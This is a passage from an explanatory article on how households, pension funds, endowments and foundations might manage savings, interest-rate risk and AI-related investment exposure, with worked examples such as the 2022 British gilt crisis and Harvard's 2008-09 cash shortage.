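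In 2023 Mowshowitz described his own mortgage as a good deal that AI made better, but that loan had a very favourable rate. At today's higher rates, a household that holds $100,000 in cash at 4% instead of paying down a 7% mortgage gives up $3,000 a year. The gain could also fail to appear when the household most needs it. In Maresca's 2026 model, wages erode while safe interest rates fall towards zero, and a family that can't make its payments may lose the house. In many other countries lenders fix the rate for only a few years, so the protection soon runs out.

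**Owning a home** protects a household against steep rent increases if land becomes scarce. House prices could still fall when interest rates rise, because the monthly payment on a $300,000 loan at 7% covers only a $210,000 loan at 11%. For anyone who has to sell, that fall could cancel the gain on the mortgage. A family that puts $100,000 into a $500,000 house loses its whole deposit if the price drops 20%.

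Location matters too, because local wages support local house prices. Kreutter advises against property that depends on a strong market for knowledge workers, such as New York's. A programmer who owns an apartment in an area full of programmers could lose the job and the deposit in the same year. Buying a long-term home is still reasonable for a household with secure income and a reserve, but stretching to buy a second property as a bet on land isn't, because the household can't sell part of a house to cover living expenses.

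**Retirees** have little future wage income to lose, so job displacement hurts them less than it hurts workers, but a market crash hurts them more. Someone who withdraws $10,000 a year from $200,000 can do so for 41 years if the money earns 4% after inflation. If the portfolio halves at the start, it lasts only 13 years. Many retirees own technology-heavy funds, which expose them to this risk.

An annuity, which pays an income for life in return for a lump sum, removes this risk. It also protects against living much longer than expected, which matters more if AI speeds up medical progress. But most annuities pay a fixed number of dollars, so like long-term bonds they lose value when interest rates or inflation rise. If interest rates rose from 5% to 9.2%, twenty years of fixed payments would lose 28% of their value, and the buyer couldn't get the lump sum back to invest at the new rate. Inflation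 of 5% a year would cut the purchasing power of the payments by more than 60% over the same period. The insurer could also go bankrupt if everyone lived much longer.

A retiree can limit these risks by buying only enough annuity income to cover basic costs, and buying it in stages. Before buying an annuity, Americans can delay their Social Security pension. Waiting from 67 to 70 raises it by 24% for life, and the payments rise with prices.

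### What surveys show about saving

In September 2026, 27% of American workers feared that technology would make their job obsolete, up seven percentage points from a year earlier, according to Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*. In an October survey by TIAA, a retirement provider, 40% of people saw AI in the workplace as a threat to their retirement plans, as did 51% of Generation Z, the youngest adults (Cameron, *Why Gen Z’s wealth-building future could be threatened by AI*).

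The best evidence so far suggests that workers who fear losing their job to AI more often expect to save less, although standard theory predicts that worried workers will save more while they still have a job. *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers' Expectations* (Chapleau, Cooper and Hagler, 2026) analysed a national survey of American household heads from December 2024 and December 2025. Between the two surveys, the proportion of workers who expected to save a smaller part of their earnings in the next year rose from 11% to 21%. After allowing for income, age, recent saving and other differences, those who feared losing their job to AI were about eight percentage points more likely to expect this than those who didn't.

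The result doesn't mean that people have taken Musk's advice. High prices had a larger effect on expected saving than worries about AI did. Among workers who could afford less in 2025 than the year before, 35% expected to save less, compared with 11% of the others. People worried about both prices and AI were the most likely to expect to save less, which suggests that many were already short of money. The effect of AI worries also shrank somewhat once Chapleau and colleagues allowed for affordability.

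Another reason for doubt is that the survey defined the saving rate as the income people planned to save "rather than invest or spend", so a worker who moved money from a savings account into shares could count as saving less. It also recorded plans rather than actual saving. None of these surveys measured whether people who expect much from AI borrow more or hold different investments. The forum thread from 2023 has a few examples, including someone who bought technology funds with borrowed money and someone who built up savings in case AI took their job, but a few enthusiasts can't represent ordinary households.

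### Insurance against automation

An insurance policy would suit a worried worker better than AI shares. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed insurance that pays out if robots take most jobs. Suppose the household with $800,000 of human capital could buy a policy that pays $400,000 if that happens, and the chance is 10%. The fair price is $40,000, ignoring interest and the insurer's costs. With a gamma of 4, the household would be willing to pay up to $98,000. The people who would gain most from automation have good reason to sell this insurance, because they would pay claims out of enormous gains.

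Yet no such market has developed, mainly because all the policyholders would claim at once. A fire insurer can pay for one burnt house with the premiums from a thousand others. If a hundred million households each held a $400,000 policy on the same event, the bill would be $40 trillion. Only the owners of AI companies, data centres and land could pay it, and many of those companies don't exist yet.

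A policy on one person's job would spread the claims out, but workers know more than an insurer about whether their job is in danger, so those at greatest risk would buy the most cover. Some insured workers might stop trying to keep their job. The insurer would also have to determine whether AI, a recession or a poor manager had caused each dismissal.

Tying the payout to a national statistic, such as the share of adults in paid work, would avoid those disputes. But a translator whose job disappeared early could wait years for the national figure to fall far enough to trigger the payout. The buyer would also have to trust that the seller would still be solvent decades from now and that a court would still enforce the contract.

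Governments are better placed to provide this cover because they don't need to collect premiums in advance and can tax people who become rich later. Chequer and colleagues estimate their model of jobs and data partly to design insurance for workers. However, the wage gains in their early records may also help explain why demand for such insurance is still weak.

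## How pension funds can keep their promises

Households can't buy much insurance against what AI might do to wages or markets, but many workers have a defined-benefit pension, in which their employer promises them an income for life. The pension fund has to pay that income however markets perform. It can fall short if the cost of its promises rises faster than the value of its investments, and a change in interest rates often affects the cost more than the investments.

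### Why risk depends on the promises

A fund's liabilities are the present value of the pensions it has promised, and its funding ratio is its assets divided by its liabilities. A fund with a ratio of 80% has 80 cents for every dollar it needs, and members will receive less unless someone makes up the shortfall.

Measured this way, cash is risky. Suppose a fund holds $100 in cash and owes pensions that are also worth $100 today, with a duration of 15. If real interest rates fall by 1.5 percentage points, the pensions are worth $125 and the funding ratio drops to 80%, although the fund still has its $100. Long inflation-linked bonds would have been safe for this fund, because their price would have risen along with the liabilities.

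A more typical fund might hold $60 in shares and $40 in inflation-linked bonds with a duration of seven years, against the same $100 of liabilities. For simplicity, the table treats the pensions as one payment due in fifteen years and the bonds as one payment due in seven.

| What happens | Assets | Liabilities | Funding ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real rates rise 3 points | $92 | $64 | 145% |
| Real rates rise 3 points, shares fall 40% | $68 | $64 | 107% |
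| Real rates fall 1.5 points | $104 | $125 | 83% |
| Real rates fall 1.5 points, shares fall 40% | $80 | $125 | 64% |

When rates rise by three points, the fund loses $8 on its bonds, but the value of its promises falls by $36. Shares could then fall by 48% before the ratio dropped below 100%. A crash with falling rates is much worse for this fund than a growth acceleration with rising rates. Crashes with falling rates are familiar, since central banks usually cut rates in a recession.

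Recovery is also hard for a fund that is 64% funded. Its investments would have to beat the discount rate by about 4.5 points a year for ten years to close the gap, even if it paid no pensions in the meantime. Paying pensions in full lowers the funded ratio further, because each dollar paid out is a larger share of the assets than of the liabilities.

Faster growth doesn't guarantee higher interest rates, as Maresca's 2026 model showed. If real rates fell by 1.5 percentage points as growth accelerated, shares would have to rise by 35% to keep this fund 100% funded.

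### Pensions fixed in money, linked to prices or linked to wages

The result also depends on what the fund promised. Some pensions pay a fixed number of dollars, some rise with prices and some rise with wages. Many combine these, for example by rising with a worker's pay until retirement and with prices afterwards. The table gives the same fund's funding ratio under each promise, assuming share prices don't change.

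| What happens | Fixed in money | Linked to prices | Linked to wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth reaches 10% and wages keep up (real rates rise 4.2 points, wages grow 8 points a year faster) | 169% | 169% | 51% |
| Owners gain and wages lag (real rates fall 1.5 points, wages grow 1 point a year slower) | 83% | 83% | 97% |
| Inflation rises 2 points and nothing else changes | 135% | 100% | 100% |

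The 4.2-point rise follows from Chow and colleagues' estimate. If wages keep up with growth, a fund that owes wage-linked pensions needs its shares to rise almost two and a half times to stay 100% funded. Shares are the natural hedge for such a promise, but they cover it only if listed companies get a large part of the gains from growth.

Price-linked pensions are easier to fund partly because they let pensioners fall behind as the economy grows. After twenty years of 10% growth, such a pension would buy the same amount as at the start, in an economy almost seven times as large. Retired teachers would reasonably ask for more, and if the government agreed, the price-linked promise would become a wage-linked one. A fund with a funding ratio of 169% should therefore be slow to treat its surplus as spare money.

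Longer lives would raise the cost of all three kinds of pension. If AI-driven medicine extended retirement from 20 years to 25, a price-linked pension would cost 17% more at a real interest rate of 3%, and 11% more at 6%, because higher rates reduce the present value of distant payments. Randazzo warns in *The Many Ways A.I. Will Reshape Pensions* that medicine could improve faster than actuaries update their estimates, so funds would temporarily understate what they owe.

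### How American public funds hide the effect of interest rates

The tables discount pensions at market interest rates, as British and Dutch funds broadly do. American state and local funds use the return they expect on their own investments. The largest, the California Public Employees' Retirement System (CalPERS), uses 6.8% a year.

Discounting pension liabilities at an assumed return above bond yields makes them look smaller. Equable Institute's *State of Pensions 2026* (2026) puts the average funding ratio of 253 American public systems at 85%, with a total shortfall of $1.13 trillion and an average assumed return of 6.9%. If their liabilities had a duration of 15 years, discounting at the 5.07% yield on ten-year government bonds would cut the ratio to about 65%.

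An unchanged discount rate also hides changes in a fund's finances. The fund in the first table would report a funding ratio of 92% instead of 145% after the rise in rates, and 80% instead of 64% after the crash. Its board would think faster growth had hurt the fund, and would see only a little over half of the damage from a crash.

Many economists object that the value of a promise doesn't depend on what the person who made it invests in. A fund could improve its reported ratio by buying riskier assets. CalPERS's *Asset Liability Management* (2025) listed options for the board that included a portfolio with 70% in shares and a discount rate of 6.7%, and one with 75% in shares and a rate of 6.8%. Defenders answer that a state can wait out bad markets for decades and needs a realistic forecast of returns to set contributions. Both sides have a point, but the market measure better shows whether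 a fund could meet its promises if it had to stop taking risks today.

After growth accelerates, a 6.8% return target might even be too low. If real yields rose by 4.2 points, ten-year government bonds would yield more than 9%, and a fund could beat its target without owning any shares.

### Matching liabilities with derivatives

A fund can protect itself against falling rates by buying bonds with the same duration as its pensions, but it then has less money for shares. Many funds use derivatives so they can hedge and still hold shares. In an interest-rate swap, a bank pays the fund a fixed rate on an agreed amount, and the fund pays the bank the changing short-term rate. If rates fall, the fixed payments become more valuable and the fund gains. A fund can also borrow against the government bonds it owns to buy more of them, which has a similar effect.

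When interest rates move by one percentage point, the example fund's liabilities change by about $15 and its bonds by about $2.80. To cover the $12.20 difference, the fund needs a swap with a duration of 15 and a notional value of about $81. The table compares the funding ratio with no swap, with this swap, and with a swap half its size.

| What happens | No matching | Half | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
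| Real rates rise 3 points | 145% | 122% | 99% |
| Real rates rise 3 points, shares fall 40% | 107% | 84% | 61% |
| Real rates fall 1.5 points | 83% | 92% | 100% |
| Real rates fall 1.5 points, shares fall 40% | 64% | 72% | 81% |

Full matching removes the risk from interest rates alone, but it leaves the fund badly exposed if rates rise while shares fall. That combination is plausible if investors lose confidence in AI companies while those companies and governments are still borrowing heavily. Of the three options, half matching has the least bad worst case.

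Full matching also creates a need for cash. When a swap loses money, the fund has to hand over collateral, usually cash or government bonds, within a day or so. If rates rose by three points, the fully matched fund would owe about $29 in collateral and its bonds would be worth $32. If rates rose by more than about 3.3 points, it would have to sell shares. The half-matched fund could cover its collateral with its bonds until rates had risen by about 6.5 points.

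### The British crisis of 2022

By 2022 British pension funds were using this method, which they call liability-driven investment, on a very large scale. Many small pension funds invested through pools that borrowed to buy gilts (British government bonds). Suppose such a pool received £100 from pension funds, borrowed £200 and bought £300 of gilts with a duration of 20. If yields rose by 1.6 percentage points, the pool would lose £82, leaving £18 to support £200 of debt. A rise of two points would wipe out the whole £100.

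Yields had climbed for most of the year as inflation rose, which had used up part of the collateral. On Friday 23 September the government announced £45 billion of tax cuts without showing how it would pay for them, and investors sold gilts. The yield on thirty-year gilts, which had been below 4% the day before, jumped, so banks called for more collateral and managers of pooled funds asked the pension funds for cash.

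Many pension funds couldn't supply the collateral in time. Their trustees had to approve the transfer and then sell other investments, which could take a week or more. The managers therefore cut their debts by selling gilts, into a market with few buyers. The sales pushed yields up further, which led to new collateral calls and more sales. On the morning of Wednesday 28 September, the thirty-year yield passed 5%.

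That day, with several pooled funds close to running out of money, the Bank of England offered to buy up to £5 billion of long-dated gilts a day until 14 October. The thirty-year yield fell by about one percentage point within hours. When yields rose again in October, the Bank doubled the daily limit and added inflation-linked gilts. It stopped on the planned date after buying about £19 billion, less than a third of the £65 billion it had first made available. It later sold the bonds.

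Most of the pension funds involved were better funded after the crisis than before it, because higher yields had made the present value of the pensions they owed much lower. During the crisis they had enough wealth but too little cash, and some sold good assets at poor prices to raise more.

A growth acceleration could cause the same problem on a larger scale. In 2023 the Bank's financial policy committee recommended that these funds hold enough collateral to survive a rise in yields of at least 2.5 percentage points. Growth of 10% could raise yields by 4.2 points or more. If the rise took several years, funds could refill their collateral. But bond prices depend on expectations, so news that convinced investors faster growth was coming could raise yields by several points in a week.

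A central bank rescue might not work either. In 2022 forced selling caused much of the rise in yields, so the Bank of England could reverse it by buying government bonds. If faster growth had pushed yields up, a central bank could stop a spiral of forced sales but couldn't hold yields down for long without fuelling inflation.

Funds can prepare by matching only part of their liabilities, keeping far more collateral than the minimum and giving managers permission in advance to sell particular assets. They can also buy options that pay out when rates fall. Funds pay a premium upfront for these options but never face collateral calls on them.

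### How much AI the funds own

Pension funds also face risk from their shares and private investments. Equable Institute's *Equable Analysis* (2026) estimated that American state and local pension funds had $578 billion to $707 billion invested in AI-related companies at the end of June, or 9% to 11% of their assets.

The estimate in *State Pension Funds Have at Least $578 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026) has three parts. Funds among the 25 largest reported about $396 billion directly. Equable added roughly $180 billion for shares that funds don't report in detail and, in the upper estimate, about $130 billion for private equity and corporate bonds. It used a broad definition, counting 51 companies that include Apple and Tesla. These companies make up 35% of all the listed shares that the funds reported.

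The proportion of AI holdings varies widely between funds, from 18.7% in Colorado's main public fund to 17.4% in Minnesota's and 10.4% at CalPERS, according to Chief Investment Officer's *When Tech Firms’ AI Exposure Increases, So Do Public Pensions’*. Few boards chose these proportions, since most funds track indexes that weight companies by market value, and their AI holdings grew as AI companies did.

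If all the AI-related holdings halved in value and nothing else changed, the average public fund's funded ratio would fall from 85% to about 81%, which would be painful but manageable. Nvidia's fall this autumn was a partial test. Its shares lost 47.5% between 6 October and 20 November, which cut the value of the stake CalPERS had reported in June from about $11 billion to $5.8 billion, according to *There is no escaping* (John, 2026). The loss equals less than 1% of the fund. Nvidia recovered some of its value when its board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive. A general crash would do far more damage than a fall in any one company's shares.

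Benham and MacLellan, consultants at the investment adviser Meketa, argue in *AI Exposure Is a Total Portfolio Question* that most funds look for AI exposure in only one place. They estimate how much of each kind of asset depends on AI, counting power companies and data-centre developers as well as chipmakers. The table applies their estimates to a hypothetical but typical portfolio.

| Asset | Share of portfolio | Part linked to AI | Points of AI exposure |
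|---|---|---|---|
| World shares | 40% | 37% | 14.8 |
| Bonds | 25% | 2–4% | 0.5–1.0 |
| Private equity | 15% | 10–25% | 1.5–3.8 |
| Property | 10% | about 10% | 1.0 |
| Infrastructure | 10% | 10–30% | 1.0–3.0 |
| Total | 100% | | 19–24 |

A pension fund that checks only its shares misses perhaps a fifth to a third of its exposure to AI. This matters because the rest comes from the same few companies. A large cloud company may be in the fund's share index, owe it money through a bond and rent a data centre that the fund partly owns. Spreading money between these assets normally reduces risk, but all of them could lose value if that company stopped building data centres.

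The bond figure is also likely to grow. AI companies accounted for nearly half of this year's new investment-grade bonds, according to figures from the investment firm Apollo cited in 赵's *如何回避AI？*, a Chinese summary of Bloomberg's reporting.

Even careful funds can't measure their exposure to AI precisely. Many funds invest through outside managers whose holdings are hard to see. The Los Angeles County pension fund reviewed its listed and private holdings this year and put its AI exposure at between 8% and 19%, Randazzo reports. Estimates for single companies differ too. Equable puts public pensions' exposure to Nvidia at $47 billion, or 0.7% of their total assets, while the Reason Foundation, a think tank, puts it at about 2.5% of the average fund.

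### What funds are changing

Citing high share prices, CalPERS cut its holdings in the seven largest American technology companies by 26% and moved towards private equity, according to De Mel (2026) in *CalPERS cuts Big Tech holdings 26% as it expands private equity exposure*. Equable's 10.4% figure is for the fund after most or all of that cut. The move may not have made CalPERS much less dependent on AI. Markov Processes International analysed about fifty large pension funds and found that CalPERS's AI exposure relative to other funds had been rising because of its stakes in large private companies, as 赵 also reported.

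Private equity also looks safer than it is. Managers value private companies only every few months and rarely mark them down as fast as the stock market falls. According to Equable's annual report, more than 27% of American public pension assets are already hard to value. A fund that needs cash in a crash can't easily sell these assets.

Other funds have reduced their American shares. The People's Pension in Britain has cut them from 53% to 49% of its equities, compared with about 64% in the world index, according to *Pensionsjättar minskar exponeringen mot USA* (Stenlund, 2026). Large funds in Australia and Canada also hold a smaller proportion of American shares than the index does. In a survey by the consultants Marsh, about a third of 430 institutions planned to reduce their American shares over the next year, twice the proportion a year earlier.

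This is modest insurance. If American shares fell 40% and others fell 20%, the index would lose 33% and the People's Pension's shares would lose 30%. In a year when American shares beat the rest by ten points, the fund would trail the index by 1.5 points. Such shortfalls can accumulate. An index of AI-related shares beat the market by 11 points a year over roughly the past two years, so a fund with ten percentage points less of its portfolio in them would have trailed by about 1.1 points a year.

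Sovereign wealth funds, which invest for governments, also worry about market concentration. More than half of the 90 that the investment manager Invesco surveyed named it as the biggest risk in AI investing. They can wait out a downturn more easily than pension funds because most owe no fixed payments, but a government that relies on its fund for its budget may still have to sell at a bad time.

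### The total portfolio approach

A fund that manages each asset class separately will find it difficult to measure its exposure to AI across the whole portfolio. Until June 2026, CalPERS's board set a target for each asset class and let staff deviate somewhat from each one. Since 1 July the board has set only a reference portfolio and a limit on active risk. The reference portfolio, described in CalPERS's *Reference Portfolio Benchmark Transition* (2026), is 75% world shares and 25% US government bonds. Active risk is the volatility of the difference between the fund's return and the reference portfolio's return, and the limit is four percentage points a year. Within that limit, staff can buy whatever they think will help the whole fund most.

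Under the total portfolio approach, staff can move money when markets change quickly, without waiting for the board to approve new targets. Markets Media's *CalPERS Is First U.S. Pension to Adopt Total Portfolio Approach* reports that CalPERS's announcement cited a survey in which 26 large funds using the approach beat others by 1.3 percentage points a year over a decade. This is weak evidence that the approach caused the difference, because large funds with skilled staff are more likely to adopt it, and the decade was very good for funds with more in shares.

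The approach has a weakness for a fund worried about AI, because it counts cutting AI holdings as active risk. Benham and MacLellan estimate that 37% of world shares are linked to AI, so the reference portfolio has about 28% in AI. A manager who matches that portfolio takes no active risk. If the gap between returns on AI-linked shares and other shares has a volatility of 20% a year, halving the AI holding and buying other shares would use up 2.8 of the four percentage points of active risk allowed.

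The reference portfolio also leaves out the fund's liabilities, so staff could beat it every year while the funding ratio fell. The board accepted considerable risk in choosing it. CalPERS's staff estimated that a repeat of the 2007–09 crisis would cut the 75/25 portfolio's value by 43%, or about $275 billion for a $640 billion fund. They recommended it because a safer mix would have required higher contributions immediately, and their projections showed little added risk of sudden contribution increases later. Those projections are based on ordinary market forecasts. A board could add a test in which rates fall, AI shares halve and tax revenue drops in the same year.

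### Who decides, who pays and how quickly

Most pension boards meet every few months. Between two quarterly meetings, a portfolio with CalPERS's expected volatility of 12.7% a year typically moves by about 6%. If everything in markets happened ten times faster, it would move by about 20%. CalPERS reviews its investment and actuarial assumptions every four years, with a check halfway. At ten times the speed, each four-year cycle would contain forty years' worth of returns.

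Deciding in advance would help a board more than holding more meetings. It can agree today how much to match at each funding ratio, who may raise cash and how far AI exposure may drift before staff must report it. The most useful rule would cover surpluses. If rates rose by three percentage points and the price-linked fund reached a funding ratio of 145%, it could buy bonds that covered every pension for $64 and still have $29 left. Boards and politicians tend to spend surpluses instead. California raised its public workers' pensions in 1999, near the top of the internet boom, when CalPERS looked richly funded.

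Laws also limit what funds can do in a shortfall. An American company's pension plan generally can't pay full lump sums once its funding ratio falls below 80%, and has to stop members from earning new benefits below 60%. These ratios use interest rates averaged over many years, so a sharp fall in rates affects them slowly. American public plans follow state law, and many states protect pensions so strongly that contributions have to rise to cover almost any loss.

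Public employers already pay a record 31.83% of payroll into pensions, according to Equable. Anthony Randazzo, Equable's director, told John that losses on AI shares would fall first on taxpayers and on services such as schools, and later on workers if governments cut future benefits or yearly increases. He said the funds have "no obvious countercyclical strategy" and that many trustees don't know how much their funds have invested in AI.

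AI could also shrink the payroll that supports the payments. Suppose 20 of the 31.83 percentage points pay off old shortfalls, and a state uses AI to do the same work with a fifth fewer staff. The old debt would then cost 25% of payroll. If the staff cuts saved money, the state could afford it. But if a market crash and job losses reduced tax revenue at the same time, the state would owe its largest contributions when it had the least money. If economic growth stayed faster and the state could tax the gains, the debt would become easy to pay.

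Workers with a defined-contribution pension, such as an American 401(k), are not promised a set income, and no employer has to make up their losses. Their balance is what they and their employer paid in, plus the returns. Palladino (2026), in *Your Retirement Savings Are Fueling the AI Bubble*, objects that these accounts finance data centres that most Americans oppose. The trustees' choice of default fund matters more to savers who stay in it than any board vote matters to a member with a guaranteed pension. The People's Pension is a defined-contribution fund, so its decision to hold fewer American shares directly changes how much its members will have.

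These savers are in much the same position as a pension fund, because someone who plans to turn savings into an inflation-linked income can treat that income as a liability. With the same asset mix and durations as the fund in the first table, a fall in rates and a 40% crash would leave them able to buy 36% less income than they had planned. Default funds that move savers from shares into short-term bonds as they age reduce the risk from a crash but not from lower rates. Bonds that mature during the saver's retirement protect against both, provided the saver doesn't have to sell them early.

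## How endowments and foundations can spend and invest

University endowments and charitable foundations don't have to pay fixed pensions, so they can spend less after a crash. But most intend to last forever, and students, researchers and charities rely on their money every year. Their trustees have to choose both a spending rate and a portfolio, and much faster growth would undermine the usual rules for both.

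### How much a lasting fund can spend

Tobin (1974), in *What Is Permanent Endowment Income?*, described trustees as guardians of the future against the claims of the present. He thought a fair trustee should spend only what the fund can sustain while supporting the same activities forever. If a university's costs, mostly salaries, rise 2 percentage points a year faster than inflation, and its endowment earns 6% a year after inflation, it can spend about 4% of the endowment each year.

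Faster growth could raise or lower the sustainable spending rate. Suppose growth rises by eight percentage points and salaries keep pace. If returns rise by the 4.2 points that Chow and colleagues' estimate implies for real interest rates, the sustainable rate drops from 4% to 0.2%. Under the textbook equation, it stays at 4% with a gamma of 1 and rises to 12% with a gamma of 2. A board therefore can't tell from faster growth alone whether it should spend more or less.

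Volatility further lowers the rate at which a fund can sustainably spend. Philip Dybvig and Zhenjiang Qin showed that a fund that spends its average return every year eventually shrinks towards nothing, because volatility keeps wealth from growing as fast as the average return. With an average return of 6% and a volatility of 15%, the typical fund that spends 6% shrinks by about 1.1% a year. Elm Wealth's *Spending Like You’ll Live Forever* (2021) calculates that spending the average return cuts median spending by about 40% over fifty years.

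Campbell and Martin (2025), in *Sustainability in a Risky World*, calculate how much a fund can spend without its beneficiaries' expected welfare declining. When asset prices move smoothly, the maximum spending rate is exactly halfway between the return on cash and the average return on the portfolio. If cash earns 2% and the portfolio averages 6%, the fund can spend 4% a year, or less if its costs rise faster than inflation.

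### What a smoothing rule does when a fund grows or shrinks quickly

Few universities apply a fixed percentage to the latest value of the fund, because a bad year in the markets would force them to dismiss staff. Many use a smoothing rule instead. In one common version, with all amounts after inflation,

spending = 0.8 × last year's spending + 0.2 × 5% × current value of the fund

If the fund's value is multiplied by G each year, after spending, the payout rate settles at

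1% / (1 − 0.8 / G)

| Yearly change in the fund | Payout rate settles at |
|---|---|
| Doubles | 1.7% |
| Grows 30% | 2.6% |
| Grows 10% | 3.7% |
| No change | 5% |
| Shrinks 10% | 9% |
| Shrinks 20% or more | No limit |

In a boom, the smoothing rule gives the current generation too little. A fund that doubles every year pays out 3% after one year and 2.2% after two, even though it could afford far more. In a long slump, the rule spends too much. A fund that shrinks 30% a year is paying out 16% of what remains by the fifth year. Dybvig and Qin proved that this kind of smoothing eventually empties any fund that keeps a fixed part of its money in risky assets. The payout rate depends on recent returns and not on the fund's size, so a bad enough run of years can ruin even an enormous fund.

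Smoothing spending makes sense if share prices tend to recover after a fall. *Dynamic spending and portfolio decisions with a soft social norm* (2022) suggests that belief in such recoveries may explain why smoothing is so popular. In the paper's own model, which covers funds such as Norway's, the best policy is to cut spending by a larger percentage than the fund has lost, to reduce the risk of much deeper cuts later. That policy suits a world in which new companies might permanently take the profits of old ones.

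Trustees can fix the rule in several ways. The simplest is to keep the payout within limits, such as 4% to 6% of the fund's value. The doubling fund then pays out 4% instead of 1.7%. But the upper limit can force deep cuts. If a fund halves in a year, smoothing alone cuts spending by 10%, while a 6% limit cuts it by 40%.

Another fix is to adjust spending faster. The 80% weight suits an economy that changes at its usual speed. If everything happened ten times faster, the equivalent weight would be 0.8 to the power of ten, or about 11%. The payout of the doubling fund would then settle at 4.7%, but if the fund halved, spending would fall by 45% within a year. Staff contracts and degree courses would still last as long as they do now, so a university that used this rule would need a large cash reserve.

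*Shortfall Aversion* (Guasoni, Huberman and Ren, 2015) derives a spending rule for people who particularly dislike spending less than they used to. The rule keeps spending at its past peak and raises it only when the fund has grown large enough relative to that peak. In a simulation using returns from 1926 to 2012, spending usually rose and was very smooth. American shares did well over that period, so the simulation doesn't cover a lasting loss.

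A spending rule matters only if trustees follow it. *The Interaction of Spending Policies, Asset Allocation Strategies, and Investment Performance* (Brown and Tiu, 2013) found that about half of university endowments had revised their spending rules at least once. *How University Endowments Respond to Financial Market Shocks* (Brown, Dimmock and colleagues, 2010) found that universities cut payouts below what their rules called for after bad markets, but didn't raise them above the rules after good ones.

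### Why spending rules change how much risk a fund takes

A promise to spend only what the fund can sustain may lead trustees to take more risk. Campbell and Sigalov (2022), in *Portfolio choice with sustainable spending*, study an investor who must spend exactly the portfolio's expected return. When interest rates fall, this investor buys more shares even if the equity premium hasn't changed, a behavior economists call reaching for yield.

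The table shows a simple case that uses the shares from the standard example. The trustees value spending by its logarithm and discount the future at 2% a year. Without the spending rule, they would keep the whole fund in shares at any interest rate.

| Real return on cash | Best holding of shares | Spending rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 71% | 2.8% |
| 2% | 50% | 4.0% |
| 5% | 32% | 6.3% |
| 10% | 19% | 10.7% |

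When cash earns nothing, the fund can spend only what it gets from taking risk, but when cash earns 10%, shares add little to what it can spend. The rule would therefore push endowments out of shares if a growth acceleration raised interest rates, and into shares if safe rates collapsed while growth took off, as in Maresca's 2026 model. Neither shift would reflect a change in the trustees' view of how good an investment shares are. Campbell and Sigalov add that a fund that tries to preserve its value in dollars, ignoring inflation, also takes more risk when inflation is low.

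A fund can avoid this distortion by treating sustainability as an upper limit on spending. In Campbell and Martin's version, the limit doesn't affect portfolio choice.

### How Harvard ran short of cash in 2008–09

Spending rules assume that a fund can turn its assets into cash. In June 2008 Harvard's endowment was worth about $37 billion and paid for roughly a third of the university's budget. Much of it was in private equity, property and other hard-to-sell assets. Harvard had also promised to put about $11 billion more into private funds whenever their managers asked. It had invested much of its everyday cash alongside the endowment, and had signed interest-rate swaps to fix the cost of future borrowing.

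Then, all at once, share prices crashed, private funds stopped returning money, and falling interest rates left Harvard owing collateral on its swaps. The university tried to sell about $1.5 billion of its private-equity stakes, but bids were so low that it dropped most of the sale. It borrowed $2.5 billion in December 2008 and paid about $500 million to get out of swaps. By June 2009 the endowment had fallen to $26 billion. Harvard stopped building a large science complex and laid off staff. Princeton and Stanford, which had similar portfolios, borrowed $1 billion each.

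A fall in share prices can quickly leave an endowment short of cash. Suppose a university endowment has $50 million in shares and $50 million in private assets, and has promised another $30 million to private funds. Shares fall 40%, while private managers mark their assets down by only 10%. The endowment then sells shares to cover $10 million in calls from the private funds and $5 million in university spending. It is left with $15 million in shares and $55 million in private assets it can't sell, so private assets have gone from half of the portfolio to 79%. It has still promised $20 million to private funds, which is more than its remaining shares are worth.

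Harvard needed cash when raising it was expensive, much like the British pension funds in 2022, although the university was never close to insolvent. An endowment that wants to invest in private AI companies or data centres should therefore count unpaid commitments as debt, and keep enough cash and short-term bonds to cover them and a few years of spending without selling shares.

The crisis also raised the question of what endowments are for. Gilbert and Hrdlicka (2017), in *Why are University Endowments Large and Risky?*, report that endowments hold more than 75% of their assets in risky investments, which is standard advice for an individual with decades to invest. They object that a university, unlike an individual investor, exists to create and spread knowledge. Spending cuts, hiring freezes and half-finished buildings harm that mission in ways that investment returns don't measure.

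### Giving now or waiting

A foundation that expects to be useful for centuries has to decide when its money would do the most good. Philip Trammell makes the best-known case for waiting, often called patient philanthropy. Interest rates are positive partly because most people are impatient. A donor who cares as much about people in 2126 as about people today can invest the money, collect that interest, and help more people later.

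In the simplest model, a donor who cares about the logarithm of spending should give away a share of their wealth each year equal to their discount rate. If the only reason to discount is a 0.5% yearly chance of losing the money, the donor gives 0.5% a year. American private foundations generally have to pay out about 5%. With a steady real return of 5%, this donor's yearly grants would overtake those of a foundation that started with the same wealth and spent 5% a year after 51 years, and would be nine times as large after a century.

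The argument needs the recipients' need to last. Under the textbook equation, a dollar given a year later changes in value by roughly

r − gamma × (growth in the recipients' spending)

where r is the real return. The table uses a gamma of 2.

| Case | Real return | Recipients' growth | Change in a gift's value per year of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's spending grows 2% | 5% | 2% | +1% |
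| Everyone's spending grows 10% | 21% | 10% | +1% |
| Fast growth leaves recipients behind | 21% | 0% | +21% |
| Recipients escape poverty quickly | 5% | 6% | −7% |

The gain from waiting in the first two rows is 1% a year, the rate at which other people discount the future, however fast the economy grows. A yearly risk of more than 1% that a government confiscates the money, or that later trustees spend it on something else, cancels that gain. Trammell's case for waiting is much stronger if growth makes investors rich but leaves the recipients poor, and it fails if the recipients are likely to become much richer anyway.

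The opposing case is that money matters most before or during the arrival of transformative AI. AI safety research is worth little after a disaster, and laws or institutions may be hard to change once a few companies or governments have settled how the technology works. The forum post *$1 billion is not enough* argues for similar reasons that the OpenAI Foundation should start spending far more very soon. It predicts that the foundation's shares will either gain value faster than it gives money away, or crash and make its $25 billion commitment impossible to keep.

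Whether a foundation should give now or wait depends on a few estimates. Take the asset from the earlier betting example, which gains 500% in a growth acceleration and loses half its value otherwise, and suppose an acceleration has a 20% chance. Suppose also that people have a 90% chance of surviving an acceleration and that, if they do, the foundation has an 80% chance of still controlling its money. For each dollar invested now, the foundation can expect 86 cents to spend after an acceleration (0.2 × 6 × 0.9 × 0.8) and 40 cents in an ordinary future (0.8 × 0.5), or $1.26 in total. Waiting therefore does more good if a dollar always does the same good, but giving now does more if a dollar spent after an acceleration does less than about 70% as much good as one spent today.

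Donors could reasonably put that last figure close to zero if they work on preventing AI disasters, or well above 100% if they want to support displaced workers. A foundation with several causes may therefore need a different schedule for each.

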